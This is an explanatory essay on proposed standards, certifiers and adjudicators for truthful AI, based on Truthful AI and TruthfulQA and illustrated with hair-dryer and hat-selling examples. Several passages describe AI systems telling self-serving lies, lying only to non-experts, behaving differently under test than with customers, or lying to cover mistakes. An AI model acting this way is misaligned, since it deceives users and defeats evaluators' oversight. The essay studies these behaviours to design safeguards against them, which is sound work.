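# Standards Bodies and Certification Schemes for Truthful AI

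## What it would mean to certify that an AI tells the truth

Certifying an AI system as truthful would mean that an independent body measures how often the system states falsehoods and formally declares that the result meets a published standard. The idea comes from product safety, where such certification is more than a century old. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) applied it to chatbots and other systems that produce language, and proposed bodies to assess systems before release and to judge disputed statements afterwards. Evans now also directs an organisation in Berkeley called Truthful AI, which he describes as a research group and which does not certify systems.

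The vocabulary of product safety came along with the idea, and an ordinary appliance is the easiest way into it.

### The chain behind a hair dryer

A plugged-in hair dryer that falls into a bath can kill the person in it. The usual safeguard, which American regulators call integral immersion protection, is a block-shaped plug containing a circuit interrupter. A shopper cannot tell by looking at the plug whether the interrupter works, so several organisations share the job of assuring her that it does.

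Someone first has to write the requirement down. In the United States it is in UL 859, a standard for household grooming appliances. A standard is a published set of criteria for assessing a product, a system or an organisation. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the stricter international wording, which adds that the document must rest on consensus and be approved by a recognised body. UL 859 comes from UL Standards & Engagement (ULSE), a nonprofit. According to ULSE's *About Us*, its history began with William Henry Merrill, an electrical inspector who persuaded insurers to pay for a testing laboratory, which ran its first test in March 1894.

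A laboratory, which may belong to the manufacturer or to somebody else, then tests sample dryers against the standard. It produces data but does not vouch for the product.

Certification is a formal statement that something meets a standard, made by a body independent of both the maker and the user. UL Solutions, a sister organisation of ULSE, certifies appliances, including hair dryers and other grooming products. It reviews the test evidence, decides whether the product meets the standard, and if so lets the manufacturer put a mark on it.

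The shopper now has to trust the certifier instead of the manufacturer, which helps only if someone has checked the certifier. This check is called accreditation, and it is formal recognition, usually by a national body, that a certification body is competent to certify. The ANSI National Accreditation Board, for example, accredits UL LLC, a certification body within UL Solutions, for its US safety scheme. No comparable body oversees the accreditors. Carnahan and Phelps explain that accreditors declare their own compliance with a further international standard and may also assess one another. Accreditation is optional, and ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, points out that a certifier without it is not necessarily disreputable. ISO only writes standards and has never certified a company, although companies often call themselves "ISO certified".

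The last step is checking what shops actually sell. Certifiers do some of this, for instance by retesting certified products taken from the market, a practice known as surveillance. Public authorities do the rest. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) treats a household hair dryer without the protection that UL 859 describes as a "substantial product hazard". The Commission can therefore order a repair, a replacement or a refund, according to CPSC's *Hand Supported Hair Dryers*, and the law bars such dryers from import. This rule gives a private standard legal force without requiring testing or certification. For workplaces, by contrast, OSHA, the federal workplace-safety regulator, formally recognises private laboratories to certify products against its electrical standards.

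The chain lets some unsafe products through, and they may be caught only after they are sold. CPSC's *Guang Zhou Recalls Wantefully Hair Dryer Brushes* (2026) describes a seller's recall, on 10 September 2026, of about 2,295 dryers that had no immersion protection. Customers had bought them on Amazon for about $30 in February and March. One had overheated and melted, but nobody had reported an injury. Marks can also be faked. ULSE reports that an anti-counterfeiting programme with US customs led to the seizure of about 1.8 million products bearing false UL marks.

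Conformity assessment, the industry term for testing, inspecting, auditing, certifying and accrediting, means demonstrating that something fulfils specified requirements.

### Scores, ratings, audits and certificates

A chatbot company that advertises its assistant as "95 per cent accurate" is vouching for its own product. A more formal way to do this is the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which the maker attests that a product meets a named standard. Carnahan and Phelps consider such a declaration suitable where a failure would do little harm, where penalties deter bad products, or where somebody can remove them from the market. The advertisement is much weaker because it names no standard that the assistant could fail to meet.

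A benchmark score carries more information than a certificate. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers, so the score is a test result, like the laboratory's data on the hair dryer. A reader who sees a score of 92 per cent must still decide whether that is high enough and whether the questions resemble the ones her customers will ask. A rating places products on a scale, as hotel stars do. Even the worst product on the scale gets a rating, whereas a product that fails certification gets no certificate.

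An audit is a systematic, independent and documented examination of records and other evidence to determine how far an organisation or system meets given requirements. Its findings may be unfavourable. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, observes that certification requires some form of independent evaluation first. An audit can serve as that evaluation, but audits are also common without certification.

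Certificates also differ in what they cover. A product certificate covers the product itself, while a management-system certificate, such as one for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, covers how an organisation runs its processes. The Certification Working Group's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024) warned that people often mistake the second kind for the first. This matters for truthfulness because a company could keep excellent records, review its risks every quarter and hold a valid management-system certificate while selling a chatbot that is often wrong.

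Even a genuine product standard may cover the wrong things. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot standard that covers the cord but not the heating element, and so cannot assure anyone that the pot is electrically safe. Similarly, a truthfulness standard built only on general-knowledge questions could not assure anyone that a chatbot gives accurate tax advice. Carnahan and Phelps also distinguish performance standards, which for a water pipe would set the pressure it must withstand, from design standards, which would require copper of a certain gauge. They prefer performance standards where possible, since these leave manufacturers free to choose how to meet them. For a chatbot, a performance standard would limit the rate of false statements and specify how to measure it, while a design standard might require the system to look up its answers in approved sources.

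Measuring how often an AI tells the truth is harder than testing how much pressure a pipe can take before it bursts. The Certification Working Group listed features of AI that fit badly with the methods developed over a century of product testing, including software that changes gradually after release and outputs that vary by chance.

### Truthful, honest and hallucinated statements

It also matters which property the certifier measures. Suppose that a railway's chatbot answers a late traveller: "The last train leaves at 23:40."

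An AI system might say that a train leaves at 23:40 because it learned that time from the timetable, even though the railway moved the train to 23:10 last week. The system believes this false statement, so its answer is honest but untruthful.

In another version, the system has learned that the train leaves at 23:10 but says 23:40, because its training rewarded answers that keep people in the station's shops. The railway has just moved the train to 23:40, so the answer is truthful, but it is dishonest because the system believes it is false. The traveller catches her train, although she missed it in the version where the system was honest.

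Evans and colleagues define the properties by simple implications, which hold for every statement S:

- A system is truthful if, whenever it states S, S is true.
- A system is honest if, whenever it states S, it believes S.
- A system is undeluded if, whenever it believes S, S is true.

Honesty and freedom from delusion together guarantee truthfulness, since the system then states only what it believes and believes only what is true. Neither is enough alone. In practice, a system is usually called "truthful" if it rarely states falsehoods. Evans and colleagues add that a fully truthful system is almost certain to be honest as well. A system that regularly stated things it disbelieved would be fully truthful only if all those statements happened to be true, as the railway chatbot's did once.

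A certifier can check the truthfulness of a claim about a scheduled time against a correct timetable, but to check honesty it must establish what the system believes, and it is not obvious that a language model believes anything. Evans and colleagues suggest ascribing to a system the beliefs that predict its behaviour where it acts competently and that correspond to the computations producing that behaviour, though they do not insist on any one method. They also raise the problem of where to draw a system's boundaries, using the example of a company spokesperson who says something she believes but her colleagues know to be false. She has been honest, but most people would still say that the company lied. Similarly, an AI product assembled from many components could produce falsehoods without any single component asserting something it disbelieved.

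"Hallucination" is the popular, looser term for false or unsupported content that a generative model (one that produces text or images) states as fact. NIST prefers "confabulation". Most hallucinations are untrue statements, but a model that invents a departure time and happens to get it right has also hallucinated, because nothing supports its answer.

Truthfulness in this narrow sense leaves out a lot that people want from an honest adviser. It ignores motives, so a true statement chosen to mislead would pass. It almost never requires a system to volunteer information. As Evans and colleagues concede, a chatbot that said nothing at all would be perfectly truthful, so any sensible standard also has to track abstention, which is when a system declines to answer or says that it does not know.

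### Why buyers cannot check for themselves

The argument for certification starts with the seller knowing things about a product that the buyer doesn't. An older NIST primer on conformity assessment illustrates this with a component whose buyer cannot tell by looking whether it meets the requirement. Chatbot users have a similar problem. They can read the answers, but they mostly ask about things they don't already know, so they can't tell a wrong departure time from a right one by looking at it.

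Errors are harder to expose in conversation than in print. Everyone who reads a newspaper article sees the same words, so one expert reader can expose an error for everyone. A chatbot gives each person different words. Evans and colleagues worry that a system could tell the truth to people who know a subject and falsehoods to people who don't, so the people able to spot the falsehoods would never see them. Greater accuracy doesn't obviously help either. In 2021, GPT-3, then a leading language model, was wrong so often that most users knew not to rely on it. People trust a system more when it makes fewer careless mistakes, so the falsehoods that remain do more damage.

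People who cannot tell true answers from false ones don't benefit from the true ones, because they have to disbelieve both to protect themselves. This also hurts careful developers, since few customers will pay extra for reliability they cannot see.

Buyers can do some checking themselves. The traveller can look up the timetable, but the chatbot is of little use to her if she has to do that every time. A hospital can pay clinicians to test a medical assistant before buying it, but if every hospital does this, they duplicate one another's work. A user can also question the system about an earlier answer, for example by asking whether a neutral judge would find it misleading. Evans and colleagues call this truthfulness amplification, and it works only on a system that is already somewhat trustworthy.

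A certificate would let one competent body do the checking once for everybody, but its value would depend on the body and the standard. NTIA thought a voluntary scheme could help people find their way around the AI market if it were "sufficiently rigorous and independent". Truthfulness is also harder to set a standard for than electrical safety. Engineers can agree on what counts as a dangerous shock, but somebody would have to decide how many falsehoods a chatbot may state, on which subjects, and who settles what is false. The Certification Working Group argued that governments, not standards committees, should choose society's objectives for AI.

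As of October 2026, no body seems to certify truthfulness as such. Companies can obtain certificates for how they manage AI, and a few commercial schemes include hallucination testing among many requirements. In April 2024 the Certification Working Group described AI certification as "almost ready but not running yet". That is now out of date for AI in general, but certification for truthfulness still seems further off than "almost ready".

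## October 2021: a proposed standard against negligent falsehoods

In October 2021 Evans and colleagues proposed that AI systems should avoid "negligent suspected-falsehoods", or negligent falsehoods for short. These are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, where an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. A certifier could use this standard to decide which of a chatbot's statements count against it. Counting every false statement doesn't work well, because often nobody knows for certain whether a statement is false, and because some falsehoods are nobody's fault.

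### Why the standard covers so little

Ideally, an AI system would avoid falsehoods, avoid misleading people with true statements, be clear and informative, and be open about the limits of its knowledge. Evans and colleagues call this broad truthfulness. They want AI systems to have it, but they doubt that anyone could write a precise standard for it. Two fair-minded inspectors could easily disagree about whether an answer was clear enough, so developers would not know what they had to do, and an institution enforcing the standard would struggle to look fair. Narrow truthfulness only concerns whether the system states falsehoods, whatever their effect on the listener.

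A standard against *damaging* falsehoods would be closer to the laws on human lying, many of which require proof of harm. But enforcers would have to trace the consequences of each statement, which is expensive, and they would miss victims who never found out that a system had deceived them. A standard of honesty would require knowing what the system believes.

Evans and colleagues worry most about what they call AI lies, which are false statements selected because they benefit the speaker, with little or no regard for truth. A sales system trained only to increase purchases could learn to tell such lies without its developer intending it. The standard does not mention AI lies, but it covers them without requiring proof of a motive, because a system must avoid every falsehood it could feasibly recognise.

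### From falsehood to negligent falsehood

The definition includes the word "suspected" because evaluators don't always know whether a statement is false. Sometimes they can only judge how likely it is to be false and whether that likelihood is acceptable, which depends on the subject and on how confidently the system spoke. A statement that is 60 per cent likely to be true may still be unacceptable if the system presented it as certain.

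Because the proposed standard covers only negligent falsehoods, developers aren't blamed for errors that no system could have avoided. In the railway example, the chatbot says the last train leaves at 23:40. If a tree then falls on the line and the train never leaves, the statement is false but not negligent, because everything known at the time supported it. If the railway had moved the train to 23:10 and put the new time on its website a week earlier, the answer would be negligent, because the chatbot could easily have looked it up. If the railway knew about the change but failed to give its chatbot the new timetable, Evans and colleagues would probably hold the railway responsible, as though it had deployed a system that knowingly gave the wrong time.

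Feasibility depends on what AI systems in general can do at the time. If it depended on the particular system, a company could escape blame by deploying a weak one, or one that only seemed weak.

### Judging one statement

Evans and colleagues give the example of an AI system that sells hats and states that they block almost all ultraviolet (UV) light, when they block only UVB, one band of it. The rest of this example, including every number, is invented.

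The system tells a customer, "Our hats block almost all UV light, and delivery is free." Evaluators first work out what it has claimed by splitting the sentence into a claim about light and a claim about delivery. They judge each separately, keeping in mind what came before it. Delivery is free. The claim about light is slightly ambiguous, because most customers would take it to mean all ultraviolet light, but a few might take it to mean only UVB, the part that causes most sunburn. Evaluators weight each reading by how likely a listener is to have understood the statement that way, say 90 per cent and 10 per cent. This stops the company from defending itself with an obscure reading that happens to be true.

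Next comes the ground truth process, which is the procedure for deciding whether a statement is unacceptably likely to be false. A small panel of experts could run it, or a large open group like Wikipedia's editors, or a prediction market, in which people bet on outcomes. The evaluators can use anything known by the time they judge, including facts that emerged after the statement, and the company can present evidence in its own defence. They give each reading an accuracy score between 0 and 1. For a precise claim, the score can be the probability that it is true. For a vague claim, such as "around 2pm", it is a looser measure of how close the claim comes. Laboratory reports show that the hats let through most UVA, another band of ultraviolet, so the evaluators give the reading about all ultraviolet 0.05 and the reading about sunburn 0.90. The weighted score is:

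0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.135

The evaluators still have to decide whether the system was negligent, and Evans and colleagues suggest two ways to do so. One is to compare the statement with the answers of other AI systems built for similar purposes in the same situation. If 19 out of 20 other sales systems, given the same product data, answer that the hats block only UVB or that they don't know, the system selling the hats was negligent. This test needs many similar systems, which a new or small market may not have. The evaluators could build a comparison system, but doing this for every market would be expensive, and they would have to decide how that system should balance accuracy against sales.

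The other way, which can be called the score test, uses a benchmark group of AI systems trained to predict the evaluators' scores. These systems only have to judge statements about hats, not sell them. The group should include a wide variety of methods, with limited resources so that it sets a fair bar. A statement is a negligent falsehood if both the evaluators' score and the benchmark's score are below a set threshold. Evans and colleagues leave open how to combine this test with the weighting of ambiguous readings. The simplest way is to weight the evaluators' scores and the benchmark's scores separately. If the benchmark gives the two readings 0.20 and 0.80, its weighted score is 0.26. With a threshold of 0.40, the hat seller fails.

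Small changes to the story change the verdict:

| Invented case | Evaluators' score | Benchmark's score | Verdict at a threshold of 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory reports are public when the system speaks | 0.135 | 0.26 | Negligent falsehood |
| The reports come out a year later | 0.135 | 0.71 | Probably false, but not negligent |
| A new fabric does block UVA, and the benchmark systems doubt it | 0.90 | 0.26 | Acceptable |

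A statement is negligent only if both scores are low, so a system is excused if it made an understandable mistake or knew more than other AI systems. Statements of probability get a similar exemption. If the evaluators put the chance of rain at 20 per cent and the benchmark is 60 per cent, a system that says 40 per cent isn't negligent, because its estimate is closer to the evaluators' than the benchmark is.

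A practical weakness of the score test is that people may find it easier to say which of two statements is more accurate than to score thousands of separate statements consistently.

### Disputed questions

Evaluators can judge a weather forecast for a particular day next year by comparing it with the usual weather for that place and time of year. Claims about whether minimum wages cause unemployment are harder to judge, because well-informed people confidently disagree about this without making any obvious error.

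For questions the evaluators can't settle, Evans and colleagues suggest penalising only overconfidence. Flatly stating that a high minimum wage does not reduce employment would count as a negligent falsehood. A system is allowed to say instead that the evidence seems to point that way and that many people read it differently. It is even allowed to say that the Earth seems flat to it, provided it adds that almost every scientist disagrees. Evaluators can be wrong, and a mistaken consensus is harder to correct if AI systems aren't allowed to question it. A cautious system can also be useful on disputed questions by reporting things evaluators can check, such as what surveys of economists have found.

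A system can state a probability without being cautious. If it claims to have considered all the evidence and concluded that God is exactly 72 per cent likely to exist, it is very confident in its estimate. Evaluators could call that negligent whether they thought the number too high or too low.

One way to abuse this rule is to attach a caveat to everything. Evans and colleagues expect this to irritate users enough that they will prefer systems with fewer caveats. That seems plausible for a general assistant, which people can easily replace, but less so for an insurer's chatbot, because customers would have to change insurers to get a better chatbot. Caveats may also fail to protect people from a very persuasive system. One remedy would be to require systems to state the consensus whenever they contradict it.

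### Cheap checks first, and a bar that rises

Using the full procedure for every suspicious statement would be too expensive, so Evans and colleagues propose tiers. Cheap, publicly available software would first predict what a full investigation would conclude. A case would move up a tier if the prediction was very uncertain, or if somebody, such as the company whose system made the statement, paid for a closer look. In the top tier, a panel of experts or a jury of randomly chosen people could spend a long time on one question and publish its reasons. If people trusted these investigations and could see that the software predicted their results well, they could trust the software too.

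Software that is confidently wrong would never refer the case to the evaluators, so they would also have to investigate a random sample of its high-confidence verdicts.

The bar should rise over time because, as AI improves, systems get better both at misleading people without breaking any fixed rule and at obeying strict rules. A society could start with lenient standards, while AI falsehoods are easy to detect and do little harm, and tighten them later. Under the comparison test, the bar rises automatically as the other systems improve. Under the score test, the benchmark improves too, and the evaluators can also raise the threshold. The same statement about hats could be acceptable one year and negligent a few years later. Evans and colleagues would usually set the bar low enough to keep AI affordable, but where falsehoods are especially harmful, they would accept that no system may be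 good enough to deploy yet.

The paper also argues that sanctions should rise steeply with severity. One formula it suggests weights each claim by (1 − accuracy)^a, where a larger *a* puts more emphasis on the worst falsehoods. With *a* = 1, ten half-truths with an accuracy of 0.5 weigh 5 in total, while one blatant falsehood with an accuracy of 0 weighs 1. With *a* = 4, the ten half-truths weigh 0.625 in total and the blatant falsehood still weighs 1. Evans and colleagues think that avoiding blatant falsehoods would prevent much of the harm from AI lies, and that this is achievable because a system can always decline to answer or say that it is unsure.

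### Follow-up questions

The standard permits misleading truths, so the hat-selling system could say only that its hats block UVB and leave the customer thinking she has full protection. Evans and colleagues rely on truthfulness amplification, or follow-up questioning, to solve much of this problem. The customer could ask whether a dermatologist would say the system had left out something important. If it answers no, it has stated a falsehood that evaluators can catch.

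Such questions work best when their answers can be checked. Evans and colleagues imagine a firm of AI auditors with a public record of judging which conversations were misleading. Users could then ask a system whether the auditors would object to the last few minutes of the conversation. Answers about the system itself, such as whether it chose a statement in order to persuade, are harder to check. Without tools for inspecting a system's internal workings, evaluators would have only indirect evidence, such as whether its other behaviour fitted its answer. The method also fails if the system refuses to answer, unless people learn to distrust systems that refuse.

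Amplification can also catch ordinary mistakes. Someone with a medical question could ask several related questions and check whether the answers are consistent. Suppose a system is wrong 10 per cent of the time. It will give three wrong answers in a row only one time in a thousand if its errors are independent, but one time in ten if the same misunderstanding causes all three. In the second case, the agreement between the answers will make the user more confident in a mistake. Evans and colleagues say that the errors must be at least somewhat independent, which has to be measured for each system.

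### How truthful models were in 2021

A month earlier, Evans had helped to write a test of truthfulness, *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021). Its 817 questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and finance, and are meant to elicit imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that a model gives because people often write them. Language models learn by predicting human text, so a model that does this well will tend to repeat popular misconceptions. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3 answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

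The researchers wrote questions that some people would answer falsely, tried them on the largest GPT-3 model and discarded those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote 380 more of the same kind without trying them on the model first. Since they chose the questions to be hard, the scores don't show how often a model is wrong in ordinary use.

They marked the answers themselves, without knowing which model had produced them. Each answer got one of 13 labels, each with a fixed score. "Mostly true" was worth 0.9, a mixture of true and false 0.1, and a plain falsehood 0. "I have no comment" got 1.0. An answer counted as truthful if it scored at least 0.5. This was a small working version of the accuracy scores that Evans and colleagues proposed the following month.

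The largest GPT-3, with a prompt telling it to avoid common myths, had the best result, answering 58 per cent of the questions truthfully. The human baseline was 94 per cent, but it came from one person, who answered 250 of the questions with internet access. Larger models generally did worse. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17 per cent less truthful than one 60 times smaller. But several models released soon afterwards did better, and among the largest of them truthfulness rose slightly with size.

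The 58 per cent figure makes GPT-3 look better than it was, because the prompt also told it to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain. With an ordinary question-answering prompt, it was truthful on about 20 per cent of questions, and about 18 per cent of its answers were both true and informative. The cautious prompt nearly tripled the share of truthful answers but raised the share that were both true and informative only to 21 per cent, compared with 87 per cent for the person. A standard that counted only falsehoods would have rewarded GPT-3 mostly for declining to answer.

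The test also suggested how precise a ground truth process can be. An outside checker disagreed with 7 per cent of a sample of the answer key. Lin and colleagues attributed some of this to haste, but still estimated that people who had read the instructions would disagree with 2 to 6 per cent of their evaluations. They doubted that anyone could get disagreement below 0.5 per cent on such informal questions. An answer key of this kind is too imprecise to test compliance with a standard that allows only one false answer in 200.

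Lin and colleagues also trained a smaller GPT-3 model to predict the human marks, and it agreed with them 90 to 96 per cent of the time. This model resembles the cheap software in the lowest tier. It struggled with long answers, though, and tended to misjudge qualified ones, which a standard that allows for caveats is supposed to accept. The researchers warned that a high score would not show that a model was truthful in a specialised field, and later research found weaknesses in the test itself.

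### When the evaluators know less than the system

The ground truth process depends on evaluators who understand a subject at least as well as the system they are judging. Evaluators who penalise claims they can't verify may deprive users of valuable insights, but letting those claims pass allows the system to lie freely about subjects where nobody can catch it. In 2021 Evans and colleagues thought this was not yet a problem, because a well-resourced group of experts could outperform AI on almost any question. AI could make some predictions that people couldn't, such as AlphaFold's predictions of protein shapes, but scientists could test these individually in a laboratory. Evans and colleagues expected AI to overtake experts in some subjects before others.

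The benchmark group doesn't solve this problem, because its members learn to predict the evaluators' scores. If the evaluators wrongly reject a correct but unfamiliar claim, well-trained benchmark systems will probably reject it too, and the system that made the claim will be judged to have stated a "negligent falsehood".

Evans and colleagues suggest checking how developers trained a system instead of its statements, or using trusted AI systems to judge untrusted ones. The trusted judges could improve in steps, with each new judge learning from the verdicts of a person helped by many copies of the previous judge. The simplest hope is that a system trained to tell the truth on questions people can check will also do so on questions they can't, but Evans and colleagues call it "very unclear" whether this would happen.

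### When every system makes the same mistake

AI systems are most useful as judges, or for comparison, if they make different mistakes. Evans and colleagues argue that many individual biases would cancel out in a group of systems built by different developers with different methods and data. They acknowledge that shared errors would remain, and the evidence suggests there are many.

Lin and colleagues compared the largest models from four families. On 25.2 per cent of the questions, all four gave a false but informative answer. If only these systems had been available for a comparison test, none would have been negligent on those questions. The researchers chose questions that models were likely to answer falsely, so the share would be lower in ordinary use.

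Better models don't seem to fix this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reported that models substantially agree even when both are wrong, and that more accurate models agree more. In one example, a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated link between them, agreed on more than 99 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasts. Across 568 forecasting questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 would mean no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The usual figure for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

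In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, though some of those correct answers may have been lucky guesses. These results show a mismatch between the definition of negligence and the comparison test. Some system chose the right answer on nearly every question, and the definition treats a falsehood as negligent if it was feasible for an AI system to recognise it, but the comparison test finds negligence only if almost all the other systems do better.

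How much this matters depends on the purpose of the standard. It seems fair not to punish a developer for a mistake that every system makes. But someone who relies on a certified system for legal advice is just as badly off if every other system would have misled her too. Shared mistakes are also hard to excuse when they are profitable. If every hat seller's system learns that exaggeration sells, they will all pass the comparison test, a problem that Evans and colleagues recognise. The score test should do better, because the benchmark systems learn from the evaluators and have nothing to sell. It could also catch a popular misconception once the evaluators had spotted it and trained the benchmark systems on it. Mistakes that the evaluators share with the systems would still pass both tests.

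## October 2021: the proposed certifiers and adjudicators, and the first objections

Evans and colleagues proposed two kinds of institution to apply the standard against negligent falsehoods. Certifiers would evaluate AI systems before deployment, and adjudicators would rule on statements that people challenged afterwards.

Suppose a software company builds the hat-selling system and a shop puts it on its website. The software company is the developer. The shop is the principal, meaning that it decides where to use the system and may set its objectives. The customer is the user. One organisation can hold several of these roles, as when an airline builds a chatbot for its own website.

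If the system exaggerates because the software company trained it carelessly, the software company is responsible, but if the shop instructed it to exaggerate, the shop is responsible. The two can also agree in their contract on who carries the risk. If the system reasonably relied on a data sheet that turned out to be false, Evans and colleagues would usually blame neither company, because the falsehood wasn't negligent.

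### Why the rules for human liars aren't enough

Evans and colleagues expected the laws, social pressure and market forces that already limit how much people lie to work less well on AI. Laws against deception often require an intention to deceive, which is hard to attribute to software. A chatbot has no reputation to lose, and its owner can claim that a lie was an accident. A company that uses human staff to deceive a million customers has to hire many people, any of whom might talk to a journalist, whereas with software it only needs to pay for computing.

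*Truthful AI* also argued that a high standard of truthfulness would be less burdensome for AI than for people. Nobody can test a person in advance and certify that she will always be truthful, and recording everything people say would be intolerable, whereas a shop could record everything its chatbot says. Some developers might build systems that couldn't be made to lie, even by the people or organizations they act for. If the institutions enforcing the standard went wrong, people would still be free to say what they liked.

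### Certifying one system

What the certifier can learn about the hat seller depends on its access. Anyone who can visit the website can count falsehoods, so an independent body could do this without permission. To examine how the software company trained the system, the certifier needs the company's cooperation, which it might get by promising confidentiality.

The certifier measures how often the system states negligent falsehoods in typical conversations, but the rate depends on what the number of falsehoods is divided by. Suppose the system makes 100 claims in ten test conversations and two of them, or 2 per cent, are negligent falsehoods. The developer could halve that percentage by training the system to add 100 obvious truths across those conversations, such as that people wear hats on their heads, but there would still be one negligent falsehood for every five conversations. Evans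 and colleagues therefore suggest using several measures together.

The test conversations have to resemble real ones. Measuring a rare fault takes thousands of conversations, so the certifier would need software to play the customer and mark the answers. If the system behaves differently with software than with people, it could pass the test and then lie to customers. Human testers avoid this problem only if they talk as customers do, which is feasible when testing a shop's sales assistant but much harder with a general assistant that people ask about anything. One remedy is to search the system's first few hundred real conversations for falsehoods, if the customers consent. After a minor update, the certifier can reuse conversations with the old version.

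An average can hide a few terrible answers, so the certifier also looks for the worst ones. People and software search for questions that make the system state a severe falsehood, possibly with tools for inspecting its internal workings. Evans and colleagues doubted that any system could get through such a search without a single negligent falsehood, because neural networks behave erratically on some inputs. The comparison test makes passing even harder, because most other systems would answer any given trick question correctly. A wrong answer would therefore count as negligent, even though each of those systems would fail on some other question.

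Evans and colleagues suggested a weaker demand that a system might be able to meet, which is that it never lies to cover up a mistake. Each time the search finds a falsehood, software asks follow-up questions. If the system has said that the hats block almost all ultraviolet light, the software asks whether they block UVA and what the laboratory reports show. The system passes if it gives its best answers and admits the mistake when they contradict its earlier claim. It fails if it invents a laboratory result to defend itself. Evans and colleagues present this as one idea that further research might reject. It seems a good one, because follow-up questions are the main protection they offer against misleading truths, and the questions are useless if the system lies in reply.

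The certifier could also check calibration, meaning whether the things a system calls 90 per cent likely turn out to be true 90 per cent of the time. This check is useful, but a dishonest system could easily pass it. A system that gives a probability of 90 per cent to nine obvious truths and one obvious falsehood is perfectly calibrated, yet seriously misleads people about the falsehood. The certifier could also look for cases where the system's statements contradict its apparent beliefs, or ask whether its training rewarded lying. If a system is usually truthful and its statements always match its beliefs, its rare falsehoods are probably not chosen to do harm.

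### The certificate and how to lose it

If the system passes, the shop can show the certificate to customers. A careful customer would check that the shop runs the system she is talking to, that the shop claims it is certified, that a well-known certifier confirms this, and that no certifier has ever withdrawn a certificate from the shop. Evans and colleagues hoped that software would make these checks for her. A company could also cryptographically sign its system's statements so that anyone could confirm where they came from.

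None of this proves that the shop is running the version the certifier tested, and they knew of no general solution to that problem. They suggested occasional audits, with severe consequences, including loss of the certificate, for a company that had swapped systems. A certifier could also withdraw a certificate if the system turned out to be untruthful in use.

Customers who trust a certificate are mostly relying on the company's fear of losing it. That fear should work well on a large retailer with years of sales ahead of it, but it would do less to restrain a seller who planned to disappear after one summer.

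### Judging one complaint

Suppose a customer buys a hat, gets sunburned and complains that the system told her the hat blocked almost all ultraviolet light. The adjudicator first needs a record of the conversation, including what came before the statement. Without one, it can only weigh her account against the shop's. Evans and colleagues imagine systems whose statements are all recorded in case someone challenges them, with software doing some or all of the judging to save money and protect privacy.

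The adjudicator then applies the procedure for negligent falsehoods, collecting local evidence such as which product data the shop had supplied. The hat seller failed the score test on this claim, so the customer wins. The adjudicator may rule only on that statement, or the complaint may lead it to examine whether the whole system meets the standard.

Promises need their own rule. If the system says the hat will arrive by Friday and the shop doesn't send it, Evans and colleagues would probably call the statement negligent unless something unexpected had happened. Otherwise a system could promise anything, since nobody can show that a statement about the future was false when the system made it.

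Many rulings would be provisional. The adjudicator would keep reviewing them, even without a new complaint, and where possible would cancel the penalty if the statement turned out to be true. This review matters more than it would in an ordinary court because a ruling that a claim is false gives every developer a reason to train its systems not to repeat it. A mistaken ruling could therefore keep all of those systems from stating a true claim.

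### What each institution needs

Evans and colleagues compared the two institutions by what they require and how they could go wrong:

| | Certification | Adjudication |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Thorough access to the system before release | Records of what the system said, with the context |
| Technical ability | A way to assess the truthfulness of a whole system | A way to judge a large volume of single statements |
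| Surroundings | Certified systems get different treatment from uncertified ones | People can challenge many statements, and somebody can punish violations |
| Institution | A guarantee that the deployed system is the certified one | Means of gathering local evidence about doubtful statements |
| Main dangers | Certifiers who can't evaluate new designs hold up innovation, or somebody abuses the process to demand "brainwashed" systems | Poor rulings discourage original ideas, or somebody captures the process to censor particular claims |

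A society could use either institution alone, but Evans and colleagues saw an advantage in having both, because each can catch problems the other misses. The certifier can stop a bad system before it harms anyone, but it sees only test conversations. The adjudicator deals with real conversations, but only after the damage, and probably only when somebody notices it. The burned customer knows that something went wrong, but a customer who paid too much because the system misdescribed a rival's hat may never find out.

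Keeping certifiers and adjudicators separate also makes it harder for one group to control what counts as true. The argument for choosing only one is cost, since a small market might be able to afford an adjudicator but not the certification of every system.

They also suggested an organisation that tests systems already in use, tries to make them say false things and publishes the results, much as a consumer group tests products bought in ordinary shops. It could tell certifiers when a deployed system behaves worse than the certified one, and it could bring the failures it found to an adjudicator. It seems the easiest of the three to start, since it needs neither the developer's permission nor any power to punish. But a company can ignore it if customers don't read its reports.

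Any of these might be a new organisation, a department inside a technology platform, an existing standards body with an extra duty, or a loose network of volunteers like Wikipedia's editors.

### Few systems or many

Cutting the rate of negligent falsehoods from one statement in five to one in ten would help, but users still couldn't rely on the systems' statements. Most of the benefits Evans and colleagues hope for require nearly every system presented as truthful in some field to be truthful in it. How to achieve that depends on how many capable systems there are.

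If only a few companies control AI systems that can make plausible statements, a government can regulate those companies directly. Their own principles or commercial interests might also restrain them. Apple, for example, might see an advantage in requiring certification for its app store. This was roughly the situation in 2021, but Evans and colleagues expected it to change because other groups often reproduced the best AI results within months.

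All of these controls weaken when there are many systems. Some developers won't share the principles, and others will be in countries where the law can't reach them. Customers comparing dozens of products on price, speed and features may not notice truthfulness, and some buyers will want a system that lies for them.

For such a world, *Truthful AI* suggests "walled gardens", platforms whose owners decide what gets in. An app store or marketplace could admit only certified systems, so shoppers wouldn't need to look for certificates or even know about the rule. The platform would enforce it to protect its reputation, since critics would notice if it kept hosting systems that lie. A certifier would then have to persuade only a few gatekeepers instead of thousands of developers. This also gives the gatekeepers a lot of power, and a platform that sells its own assistant may not judge its competitors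 fairly. The rule doesn't protect people who use systems outside the platform.

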